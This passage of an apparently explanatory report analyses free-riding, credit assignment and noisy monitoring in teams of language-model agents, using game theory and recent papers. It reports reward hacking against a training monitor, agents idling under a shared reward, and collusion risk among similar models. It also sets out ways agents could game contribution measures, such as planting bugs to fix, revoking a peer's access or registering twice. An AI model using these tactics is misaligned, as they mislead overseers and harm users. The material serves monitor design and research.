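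With T = 5 and S = 0, the fear disappears at 0.4 and the temptation at 0.8. Between those values the agents are in a snowdrift game, so they need a record of whose turn it is to do the work. Above 0.8, each agent does best by cooperating, whatever the other does.

With T = 4 and S = −2, the temptation to defect disappears when w reaches one third, but the fear of being exploited lasts until w reaches 1. Between those values, the agents are in a stag hunt. Cooperating is worthwhile for an agent only if it thinks its partner will cooperate with probability above 3(1 − w)/2, which is 0.75 when w is 0.5 and 0.3 when w is 0.8. Because this threshold falls as w rises, a less reliable monitor may be enough to reassure the agents.

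In some tasks, agents need assurance about each other even when they share their payoffs fully. For example, neither agent can repair the broken test suite alone. If only one works on it, that agent wastes the repair cost of 4, which each agent counts as a loss of 2 under full sharing. If both work, each gains 2. An agent should therefore start only if it thinks its partner will help with probability above 1/3, compared with 2/3 without any sharing. Agents with identical payoffs still face a coordination problem, because they can leave the suite broken if each expects the other to stay out.

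### Shared output and private effort

A group reward often covers what the agents produce, but each agent still bears the burden of its own work. Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analysed this arrangement, and Border's lecture notes of the same title describe the standard model. In that model, only the team's total output is observable, so each member's pay can depend only on that total. The shares must also add up to the output, a condition economists call budget balance.

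Suppose four agents each choose an effort e, the team's output is the sum of their efforts, and effort e costs the agent e²/2. If they split the output equally, agent i receives

(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)/4 − eᵢ²/2.

The agent receives a quarter of the output its extra effort adds, while its marginal cost of effort is eᵢ, so it stops at an effort of 0.25. The group receives all of the extra output, so the efficient effort is 1.

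| | Equal shares | Efficient effort |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per agent | 0.25 | 1 |
| Team output | 1 | 4 |
| Total cost of effort | 0.125 | 2 |
| Net payoff per agent | 0.22 | 0.50 |

Changing the shares cannot fix this. An agent will choose an effort of 1 only if its pay rises by a full unit when output rises by one unit. For all four agents to do so, their combined pay would have to rise by four units for every extra unit of output.

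Holmstrom concluded that someone outside the team should run an incentive scheme that does not balance the budget. For example, the scheme could pay each of four agents 1 if their total output reaches 4, and nothing otherwise. If three agents each put in an effort of 1, the fourth nets 0.5 by doing the same and at best 0 by doing less. The outsider doesn't have to find out who did what. But the agents can also settle on doing nothing, because if the others do nothing, a single agent would have to put in an effort of 4, at a cost of 8, to earn 1. And if luck affects output, all four can lose their pay over a small shortfall even though nobody shirked.

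Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that Holmstrom's solution does not generally work for agents that dislike risk. He also analysed a "massacre" contract, which keeps the budget balanced by punishing all but one of the agents when output is low. This contract can achieve efficient effort in more cases than any other budget-balancing contract, again without identifying the shirker.

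Budget balance is less of an obstacle in training AI agents, because a training reward is only a number. A designer can credit each of the four agents with the whole output, which gives each a reason to choose an effort of 1. This is harder when the reward is money or computing time, which the agents' principals have to divide among themselves.

The designer can also make the agents share their costs. If each agent puts weight w on the group's average payoff, including everyone's effort costs, it chooses an effort of 1/(4 − 3w). Effort is 0.4 when w is 0.5 and 0.77 when w is 0.9, and it reaches the efficient level of 1 only when w is 1. A small error in w causes only a small error in predicted effort, unlike in the public goods game.

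### Free-riding under a fully shared reward

The two agents that miscounted the letters in ELLIPSE shared the whole reward, yet one of them contributed almost nothing. This surprised Zhang and colleagues, who had expected turn-taking to discourage laziness because a trivial reply gives the next agent less to work with.

To measure a turn's influence, Zhang and colleagues had the model predict the next turn twice, once normally and once with its attention to the earlier turn blocked. They then measured how much the two sets of predictions differed, using KL divergence. A small difference means the earlier turn had little influence. The reasoning agent's influence rose slightly early in training, then fell almost to zero. A turn with little influence might still be useful, for example if it correctly confirms a partner's calculation.

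Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training method, which divides each conversation's update by its number of turns. If one conversation reaches the right answer in two turns and another in four, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/4 in the long one. The short conversation therefore has the larger effect per turn unless the undivided update from the long one is larger by at least the ratio of their lengths, which is a factor of two here.

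They also write that when two conversations both end in a wrong answer, the shorter one receives the smaller penalty. Their formula implies the opposite, because dividing by fewer turns makes negative updates larger as well as positive ones. The bias towards short conversations should therefore come from the conversations that succeed.

On MATH500, the pair scored higher when Zhang and colleagues revised the training method.

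| Version of the two-agent system | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0 |
| Trained on the shared reward | 74.4 |
| Trained on the shared reward, with a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6 |
| Trained with the revised method | 78.4 |

The revised method no longer divides by the number of turns, gives extra credit to influential turns, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. One table in the paper gives the method's score as 78.6, compared with 75.5 for a single agent trained on its own. Each score has a standard error of nearly 2 points.

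The averages over seven mathematics benchmarks are more convincing. With the same 7-billion-parameter model, the pair trained on the shared reward averaged 52.0, the single agent 55.1, and the pair trained with the revised method 58.4. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the averages were 57.2, 58.1 and 62.5, in the same order. Adding a second agent therefore made the system slightly worse until the researchers changed how training assigned credit.

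On OlympiadBench, a set of harder problems, the full method scored 52.3, and undoing any of three changes lowered the score. It fell to 47.9 when the researchers restored the division by turns, to 45.3 when they removed the credit for influence, and to 50.6 when they removed the restarts.

In another attempted fix, Zhang and colleagues had a separate model score the quality of each turn and added that score to the training signal. Training collapsed after about 30 steps. They attribute the collapse to reward hacking, in which the agents learned to raise the score without doing better work. Agents can therefore learn to exploit a monitor whose judgements feed into their training.

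Free-riding can arise without a motive, so a designer who trains agents on a shared reward should still monitor each agent's contribution. One easy check is to compare the team's performance with that of a single agent that had the same training. If the team does no better, one of its members may be idle.

### Copies that work for different users

Two copies of a model can have the same values and still pursue different outcomes. Suppose both are bidding for the last free hour on a computing cluster. Each has the instruction "get the best result for my user", but "my user" refers to a different person for each copy. If neither copy gives any weight to the other's user, their shared weight is zero even though their software is identical. A commenter on Hanson's post similarly argued that emulations would gain little from sharing the value that the individual is paramount.

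Shulman recognised that an emulation might care about its own future copies but not about others made from the same original. He noted that if such an emulation planned to make two copies and cared equally about both, it would want them to care equally about each other. A designer can likewise write goals that refer to everyone's results, such as "get the best result for all the users on this cluster". But a user who is paying for an agent may not want it to give way to another user's agent.

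Copies with conflicting goals might still cooperate because they reason alike. An agent that expects its partner to reach the same conclusion will think the partner is likely to match its choice, whether it cooperates or defects. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) model this idea in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* In their model, an agent considering a change of action assumes that its partner will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its current action.

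Their prisoner's dilemma had payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Starting from mutual defection, an agent that switches to cooperation expects 2b instead of 1, so it gains by switching if b is above 1/2. Mutual cooperation is also stable if b is above 1/2, because an agent that switches to defection then expects b + 3(1 − b), which is less than the 2 it gets by cooperating.

Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason this way. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that, once chosen, would lead the agent to expect the best outcome, so a partner's similarity counts in favour of cooperating. Under causal decision theory, only an action's effects matter. One agent's choice does not cause the other's simultaneous choice, so this theory recommends defection however similar the agents are.

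Kundu and colleagues tested nine models by telling each that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own. They instructed the models to maximise their own points and sampled each decision ten times. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine went from always defecting at 0 per cent similarity to always cooperating at 100 per cent, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. The other three did not follow this pattern:

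- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity. In its written reasoning it tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker, as causal decision theory does.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most, at 70 per cent, when the similarity was 80 per cent, and went back to defecting at higher levels. In some answers it argued that two identical reasoners would both see that defection was the better choice.
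- GPT-4o mixed the two actions throughout, and cooperated only slightly more as similarity rose.

The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and seldom about the group's welfare. The cooperation that did occur seems to have come from expected similarity between the agents rather than a shared objective, which makes it sensitive to details that would not matter to a real team. When Kundu and colleagues described the agents by how different they were instead of how similar, Claude Haiku 4.5 defected at every level of difference, and Gemma 4 cooperated only when the difference was zero.

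Cooperation was also harder to achieve in a public goods game with three players. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 never cooperated more than 42 per cent of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 did not cooperate at all, and only Gemini 3 Flash did so at high rates. In theory the required similarity was still 1/2. But if each of two partners has an even chance of following an agent's choice, the chance that both do is only 1/4. For a public goods game of any size, the model gives a threshold of

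b > (N − α)/[α(N − 1)].

This is the same formula as for a weight on the group's total payoff. In the seven-agent game, the agents would need to be at least 56 per cent similar.

The models were also poor judges of whether to trust a similarity score. Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how an agent makes decisions. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated on the basis of the score. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored it, but when it was 100 per cent, they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively. An agent that could forge a high score could therefore persuade some partners to cooperate and then exploit them.

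Similarity scores based on real behaviour gave mixed results. When the researchers calculated similarity from how often two models gave the same answers to questions about moral dilemmas or personality, the models achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. When they used answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the figure was about 2 per cent. It rose to 62 per cent when the models judged their similarity themselves from each other's answers and explanations on the same exam, perhaps because they overestimated how alike they were.

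Exact copies would avoid this uncertainty, but Kundu and colleagues note that such copies would need the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Agents that serve different users rarely have the same instructions. A designer who relies on similarity therefore still has to measure it and protect the score from tampering. High similarity also carries a risk, since agents that cooperate easily with each other may also collude more easily against their users.

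*Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010) compared software superorganisms to social insects. Social insects police each other even though they are close relatives. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, but other workers eat most of these eggs. In 2006 Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp and found that fewer workers laid eggs in species where nestmates destroyed such eggs more effectively. Workers showed more restraint in species where nestmates were less closely related, because policing was stricter there. Closer relatives showed more restraint only in colonies without a queen, where policing largely breaks down. A worker is more closely related to her own sons than to her brothers, so even sisters have partly divergent interests, much like copies of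 a model that serve different users.

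## Measuring what each agent contributed

In Holmstrom's model, agents hold back effort because the designer can observe only the team's total output. If the designer could measure what each agent added, the problem would disappear. In the example where four agents' efforts add up to the output, paying each agent what it added gives it a reason to choose the efficient effort of 1, and the payments still add up to the output.

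The output alone doesn't reveal how much each agent contributed. A report by two agents may look the same whether each wrote half of it or one wrote it all. A poor report suggests that an agent fell short, but if another agent covered for it, the report may still be good. The designer therefore needs a record of what each agent did, or an estimate of what the team would have achieved without that agent.

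### Activity logs

The easiest measure is a count of each agent's messages, tokens, tool calls or commits (saved changes to code), which most systems record anyway. A count shows when an agent has stopped working altogether. It is little help in judging how much was contributed by an agent that keeps busy, like the one in the AI Village that repeatedly searched the project's history.

Counting the tasks an agent carries out can also undervalue it. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four sizes of the Qwen3 language model bid for search and coding tasks by submitting short plans. All four models scored the plans, and the winner carried out the task. The researchers then estimated each model's contribution by running the auction with different subsets of the models. When the models had no memory of past auctions, the largest one contributed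 most at every level of difficulty, although it did not always carry out the most tasks.

Alazraki and colleagues attribute this to the largest model judging the others' plans. Another possible reason is that it solved tasks that the smaller models could not. A count of completed tasks would miss both contributions.

### Removing one agent

A more direct approach is to run the team without an agent and see how much the score falls. Let v(S) be the score when only the agents in the set S take part, and let N be the whole team. The leave-one-out credit of agent i is

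v(N) − v(N without i).

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, call this kind of reward a difference reward. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer analysed such rewards in 2001. Some versions replace the agent's action with a fixed default instead of removing the agent.

A difference reward gives an agent a good incentive because the second term does not depend on what the agent does. The agent can raise its reward only by raising the team's score, and it receives the whole increase instead of a 1/N share. It may still hold back if effort has a downside for the agent that the score does not include.

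Leave-one-out credit, the drop in the team's score when an agent is removed, is a poor way to divide a real budget because the credits need not add up to the team's score. If a task worth 1 point requires two agents, removing either one loses the point, so each gets a credit of 1. If either agent could do the task alone, each gets 0.

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and others introduced COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which avoids the extra runs. It trains a separate network, called a critic, to predict the team's score from the situation and everyone's actions. An agent's credit is the predicted score for the action it took, minus the average predicted score over all the actions it could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. The average weights each action by how likely the agent was to choose it.

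Suppose the critic predicts 10 if an agent makes a repair and 4 if it waits, and the agent does each half the time. The average is 7, so the agent gets +3 for repairing and −3 for waiting. But if the agent always waits, the average is 4 and it gets 0 for waiting. Because COMA compares an agent's action with its own average behavior, its credits can guide training but would not expose a habitual free-rider.

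COMA was also designed for agents with a short list of possible actions. A language model's action is a whole message, and *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that nobody can list all the alternatives to a message, so researchers have to sample them.

### The Shapley value

Leave-one-out credit is misleading when agents can substitute for each other. Suppose a team has to find a fact and write it up. A and B can each find the fact, and only C can write. The teams AC, BC and ABC score 1, and every other combination scores 0. Removing either A or B from the full team leaves the score at 1, because the other can still find the fact. Leave-one-out therefore gives A 0, B 0 and C 1, even though C would score 0 alone.

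The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is an agent's marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the team could be assembled. For a team of n agents, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of agents that does not include i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in S arrive before i. With three agents there are only six orders, so it is easy to list them all.

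| Order of arrival | Agent whose arrival raises the score to 1 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C gets 4/6, and A and B get 1/6 each. The shares always add up to the team's score. Agents that make the same difference to every possible team get equal shares, and an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick et al., 2025) proposes Shapley values as a training signal and claims that an agent that duplicates another's work earns almost no credit. The example contradicts this, since A and B are duplicates and still get 1/6 each. If the task did not require C, they would get 1/2 each.

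The main drawback is the number of runs. The table counts the full team's run and assumes that one run per combination is enough.

| Measure | Runs with 3 agents | Runs with 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 11 |
| Exact Shapley value | 7 | 1,023 |

A designer can reduce the cost by sampling some of the orders, at the price of a less precise estimate.

### Who did the work and who copied it

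Neither leave-one-out nor the Shapley value shows whether B found the fact or copied it from A. Both depend only on the scores of different teams, and those scores can be the same in either case.

Suppose B can find the fact but copies A's answer whenever A is present. If the designer reruns the task without A, B has nothing to copy and does the work itself. BC therefore scores 1, as it would if B had worked honestly all along. The rerun measures B's ability, so the designer can't use it to tell whether B did the work in the original run.

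Hiding A's messages while keeping the rest of the original record does not reveal copying, because B's copied answer is still in the record and BC scores 1 even if B could never have found the fact on its own. To detect copying, the designer has to check whether B opened any sources and whether it had read A's message before it answered. Activity logs are useful for this, though they are a poor measure of contribution by themselves.

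### Replaying part of a run

Replay measures the effect of a single message. The designer restores the system to the moment before the message, deletes or replaces it, and lets the agents continue. *The Trace Is the State* uses this procedure in a training method called C3. Because replay runs the alternative rather than estimating it, the main source of error is random variation between runs.

Averaging out that variation can take many runs. Suppose a team succeeds about half the time and one message changes its chance of success by 10 percentage points. The designer would need roughly 200 runs with the message and 200 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. Doing this for each of 100 messages would take 40,000 partial runs. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), likewise lists as a limitation that C3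 needs more computation as runs get longer and include more messages. Replay also requires a system the designer can reset, which rules out steps such as sending a real email.

The result depends on what replaces the missing work. Yang and colleagues suggest replaying the original run up to the removed agent's first turn, and from then on replacing that agent's output with either nothing or the output of a fixed reference model. Suppose the team scores 0.6 with the agent, 0 with a blank in its place, and 0.8 with a competent substitute. The agent's credit is +0.6 against the blank and −0.2 against the substitute. Comparing the agent with a substitute is more useful for finding free-riders, because even a careless answer can be better than none. A negative credit could still mean that the agent was unable to do better.

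### Credit as a training signal

Most recent credit systems for language-model teams are meant to improve training. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, in which a planner divides a question into subtasks and workers search the web or run code. SHARP measures a worker's credit by masking its output and having the system answer again. In one example, a worker found the correct figure of 92 per cent for a question about population history. When that output was masked, the planner guessed 85 per cent from memory, so the worker earned the full credit of 1.

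SHARP gives each worker leave-one-out credit, although its name refers to the Shapley value. Two workers that found the same fact could therefore both get 0. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as 0.

After training with this credit, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the strongest rival method. The much larger gains in the abstract, 23.66 and 14.05 per cent, are relative improvements over the average scores of several single-agent and multi-agent baselines, some of which were untrained. Computing credit for every worker raised the time per training batch from about 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained system used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100.

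After training, 12.96 per cent of worker calls had positive credit and 4.40 per cent had negative, leaving about 83 per cent with none. A monitor that treated zero credit as evidence of free-riding would flag most calls, even though the system was working better than before training.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also assigns credit by removing an agent's contribution and measuring how the result changes, in pairs where one agent thinks and the other solves. A second method in the paper uses the agents' ratings of themselves and each other, but the actual result still determines most of the reward. Explicit credit often improved mathematical reasoning, though the gains varied between models and datasets. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses replay to improve agents' prompts instead of their weights.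 Its method credits an agent for gathering information only if the resulting gain exceeds the agent's private cost, which addresses the incentive to skip this work.

A better score after training doesn't show that a measure can identify a shirker. Training averages credit over thousands of runs, so much of the noise cancels out. A monitor may have to judge one agent on a handful of runs, and a mistake can lead to an undeserved sanction.

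### Estimating credit from a single run

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) estimates Shapley values without reruns. A language model traces each part of the final answer that earned points back to the statements that supported it. The method then identifies which sets of agents were sufficient to produce that part and divides the points among them.

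In one of the paper's examples, agent B supplies the key evidence and E uses it to write the answer. C rewrites B's evidence, but E does not need the rewrite. B and E each get half the credit, and C gets nothing. The method can therefore deny credit for some copying if the language model correctly identifies where each statement came from. A free-rider might still rephrase another agent's finding and pass it off as independent work.

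The researchers tested the method on 50 medical questions, each answered by three agents. Their reference was the Shapley values calculated from all seven combinations of agents. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely.

| Method | Rank correlation with the reference | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 1.000 | 95.9 |
| Semantic method | 0.814 | 13.7 |
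| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 54.8 |
| One overall judgement by a language model | 0.479 | 13.7 |

This was an easy case because the agents worked independently on separate parts of each question. In four more complicated workflows, Jiang and colleagues inserted false statements into each agent's work and compared the resulting damage with the agent's estimated contribution. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.87 for medium and strong errors and 0.61 for weak ones. An agent with a small estimated contribution could still ruin the result if others depended on it. The experiment measures how much harm an agent can do when it is wrong, not whether it is shirking.

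*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead has agents estimate their own contributions and negotiate payments. In its escape-room game, one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever and the other gains 10 by leaving through a door. Their joint gain is 9 and neither can gain anything alone, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5. The agent that escapes should therefore pay the other 5.5.

The formula that the agents use after longer tasks is less reliable. As printed, it uses the agent's leave-one-out credit in every term of the Shapley average, so the average equals that credit. In the escape room, both agents could then claim the full 9.

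Hua and colleagues also compared rewards with contributions in ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by language-model agents. They estimated each role's contribution from its share of the code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. When the agents built a body-mass calculator, the chief technology officer received 25 per cent of the reward, although its estimated contribution was between 5 and 12 per cent. The programmer also received 25 per cent, but its estimated contribution was between 31 and 47 per cent. For most other roles, the reward was closer to the estimate. This is weak evidence that the agents can divide credit fairly, because the estimates are weighted activity counts, the comparison covers only two small projects, and Hua and colleagues at one point call the rewards "human-assigned".

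A designer who wants to use a contribution measure to detect free-riding should test the measure by replacing one agent with one that deliberately returns plausible but useless text. The designer can then record how often the measure ranks this free-rider last, and how often it gives that rank to an honest agent whose work the team happened not to need.

### Finding the agent responsible for a failure

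Failure attribution is the task of reading the log of a failed run and naming the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong. Research on this task tests methods against known answers. Shaokun Zhang and others introduced the Who&When benchmark for it in 2025. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), the benchmark has 184 logs, 126 from automatically designed teams and 58 from a hand-built system, and human experts agreed on the labels over several rounds.

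Researchers report two scores for methods that attribute failures to agents. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines step accuracy as the share of runs in which a method finds the earliest mistake that led to the failure. Agent accuracy is the share in which the method identifies the right agent, even if it picks the wrong turn.

Both remain low for simple methods. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a language model that screened the logs directly had these results:

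| Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built system | 53% | 19% |
| Automatically designed teams | 42% | 29% |

The paper's own method had the best step accuracy of those it compared, but every method's step accuracy was well below its agent accuracy. Agent accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because the teams are small. *POIROT* (2026) uses 121 of the cases with automatically designed teams, of which 23 have two agents, 89 have three and 9 have four. Picking an agent at random would be right about 36 per cent of the time, so an agent accuracy of 42 per cent is only slightly better than guessing.

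Who&When is also small and dated. All its logs come from systems built on GPT-4o, according to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026). A successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This gives strong evidence about which step caused the failure.

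Inserted errors can leave other clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stops after the inserted error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7 per cent of the time without any information about the task. On the AFTraj benchmark, a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but only because its better results on inserted errors offset its worse results on natural ones. A designer choosing a tool should therefore check its accuracy on natural failures.

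Naming a single culprit may also be the wrong task. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that Aegis-Bench has 24,843 inserted errors across 9,533 failed runs, or about 2.6 per run. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers.

These benchmarks are of limited use for finding free-riders. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that Who&When Pro starts from runs that have already failed and does not test live detection with a limit on false alarms. If an idle agent's colleagues do its work and the team succeeds, there is no failure to attribute.

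### How contribution measures mislead

Agents can inflate activity counts by producing visible but useless work. When the ChatDev agents built a painting program, the reviewer made both logged bug fixes, and fixes carried 15 to 25 per cent of the total weight. If the programmer had introduced a trivial bug and then fixed it, it would have made one of three fixes and gained a third of that weight, or 5 to 8 percentage points.

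Measures based on removal are harder to inflate, but an agent can sometimes increase its share by sabotaging others. Yang and colleagues argue that it cannot, because sabotage shrinks the total to be divided, but the total does not always shrink. In the example with A, B and C, if A revokes B's access to the database, AC and ABC still score 1 but BC now scores 0. The team's score is unchanged, yet A's Shapley value rises from 1/6 to 1/2 and its leave-one-out credit from 0 to 1. A monitor should therefore record changes to access and investigate agents that make themselves indispensable.

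An agent can also gain by taking part under two names. If two agents can each do a job alone, their Shapley values are 1/2 each. If one of them registers twice, the three interchangeable accounts get 1/3 each, so that agent collects 2/3. Calculating credit for each principal instead of each account prevents this when the agent's accounts all belong to the same principal.

Honest agents can also get too little credit, especially those that serve as backups. Suppose A and B each fail to find the fact 10 per cent of the time, independently, and C never fails at its own task. B then raises the team's success rate from 90 to 99 per cent. But in the 81 per cent of runs where both A and B find the fact, removing B's answer changes nothing. A designer who removed B because it seemed to contribute little would raise the failure rate from 1 to 10 per cent.

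Checking is easy to undervalue because it changes the result in few runs. Suppose a programmer makes a fatal mistake in 10 per cent of runs and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of those mistakes. The reviewer raises the success rate from 90 to 98 per cent, changing the result in only 8 runs out of 100. Planting a fatal mistake in every test run gives a much clearer measurement, because the reviewer then changes the result in 80 runs out of 100.

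The score itself may also be wrong. *Who Deserves the Reward?* includes an example question about which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that the governor, Thomas Jefferson, belonged to no formal party because none existed yet. With the worker's output masked, the system answered "Democratic-Republican". The paper classifies the worker as harmful, so the scoring evidently favoured the anachronistic answer. A designer should read the work of agents with negative credit before retraining or replacing them.

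## Judging noisy evidence of defection

Contribution measures, log reviews and failure attribution all produce errors, so a monitor that relies on them will flag some honest agents. The strength of a flag as evidence depends on the monitor's error rates and on how common defection is.

### What a flag proves

Suppose 2 per cent of actions are defections, and a monitor has a detection rate q of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate f of 0.05. In 10,000 actions, the average results would be:

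| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defections | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Cooperative actions | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 actions and 2 per cent of them, the base rate, are defections. If it flags 90 per cent of the defections and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the cooperative actions, it flags 670 actions in total. Only 180 of these, or 27 per cent, are defections, because cooperative actions are so common that 5 per cent of them outnumber all the defections.

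The calculation is easier with odds. Before any flag, the odds of defection are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A flag is q/f = 18 times as likely after a defection as after a cooperative action, so it raises the odds to 18 to 49. A second, independent flag on the same action multiplies the odds by 18 again, giving 324 to 49, or a probability of about 87 per cent.

Reducing false alarms helps more here than improving detection. If the monitor caught every defection, 29 per cent of its flags would be correct, up from 27 per cent. If its detection rate q stayed at 0.9 but its false-alarm rate f fell to 0.01, 65 per cent would be correct.

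A designer can estimate the base rate of defection from the share of actions flagged, using (share flagged − f)/(q − f), where f is the false-alarm rate and q is the share of defections the monitor flags. If f is 5 per cent, q is 90 per cent and 6.7 per cent of actions are flagged, the estimate is 2 per cent. But if the true false-alarm rate were 6 per cent, the same flags would imply a base rate of only 0.8 per cent. Checking a random sample of actions by hand, including some that the monitor did not flag, is more reliable.

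### Flags that share their mistakes

The 87 per cent figure assumes that the two flags are independent, but flags from similar models seldom are. The models have learned from much the same data, so when one wrongly flags an honest action, the other often will too. They also tend to read the same log. If the logging software fails to record an agent's searches, even monitors built by different companies may both flag the agent for doing no research.

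Language models make many of the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and others compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The models were answering test questions rather than judging other agents, so the figure may be different for monitors.

To see how much this matters, suppose the second monitor repeats the first one's verdict some of the time and otherwise judges independently.

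| Share of verdicts repeated | Probability of defection after two flags |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.2 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 | 27% |

A designer can measure the overlap by running both monitors on actions known to be honest. Independent monitors with f = 0.05 would both flag about 25 of 10,000 such actions. If the second monitor repeated half of the first one's verdicts, both would flag about 260.

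A different kind of evidence is usually more useful than another opinion on the same log. For example, if a monitor flags a reviewer for approving code without reading it, the designer can check whether the reviewer ever opened the file.

### Setting a threshold

How sure the designer needs to be that an agent defected depends on the response. Let L be the loss that acting prevents if the agent defected, and C the harm that acting does if it did not. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of defection is above C/(C + L).

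Suppose catching a defection saves 10 units. Repeating the task wastes 1 unit if the agent was honest, so it is worthwhile when the probability of defection exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A single flag is enough to pass that threshold. Removing the agent wastes 30 units if it was honest, which raises the threshold to 75 per cent. Two independent flags would justify removal, but two flags from monitors that share half their verdicts would not.

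Many monitors produce a suspicion score, and the designer chooses the score at which the monitor raises a flag. A stricter cutoff might lower the detection rate q from 0.9 to 0.6 and the false-positive rate f from 0.05 to 0.005. If 2 per cent of the actions checked are defections, 71 per cent of flags would then be correct, but the monitor would miss four defections in ten. Whether the stricter cutoff weakens deterrence depends on what the agents expect to happen after a flag.

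### How errors limit cooperation

Suppose two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and after each round a monitor publishes a single signal that both can see. The signal is a flag with probability f if both cooperated and q if one defected. The agents cooperate until the first flag and then defect forever.

Let G be the amount by which cooperating under this rule beats permanent defection. Each agent gains R − P in the present round, and with probability 1 − f there is no flag and the same prospect continues. So

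G = (R − P) + δ(1 − f)G, which gives G = (R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − f)).

An agent that defects once gains T − R immediately. It also raises the probability of losing G from the next round onwards by q − f. Cooperation is therefore at least as good as defection when

T − R ≤ δ(q − f)(R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − f)).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, this simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f).

| q | f | Required δ | Average payoff per round at δ = 0.9 |
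|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 | 3.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 2.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 2.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.63 | 2.91 |

A monitor that catches only a quarter of defections can still sustain cooperation if it raises no false alarms and the agents care enough about later rounds. The average payoff in the table depends on f but not on q, because agents that follow the rule never defect, so only false alarms can end their cooperation. The stricter cutoff in the last row is therefore better for agents with a δ of 0.9, even though it misses more defections.

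With these payoffs, if the probability of catching a defection (q) is no more than twice the probability of wrongly flagging a cooperative round (f), no discount factor below 1 is high enough to deter defection. For example, a monitor that catches 10 per cent of defections and wrongly flags 5 per cent of cooperative rounds cannot deter anyone under this rule.

Patience also does not make up for false alarms. When δ is 0.99, the average payoff with f = 0.05 falls to 1.34, because the agents now give more weight to the long period after the first false alarm. Ignoring some flags at random would help. But Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, a set of slides for a game theory course at MIT, shows that this has a limit. If both agents must always respond in the same way, the best average payoff they can sustain is

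R − (T − R)f/(q − f).

For q = 0.25 and f = 0.05, that is 2.5, no matter how patient the agents are. At δ = 0.9, they can reach it by acting on about 74 per cent of flags.

### Punishment when nobody cheated

If this kind of deterrence works, the agents never defect and every flag is a false alarm. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, found the same pattern in a cartel model.

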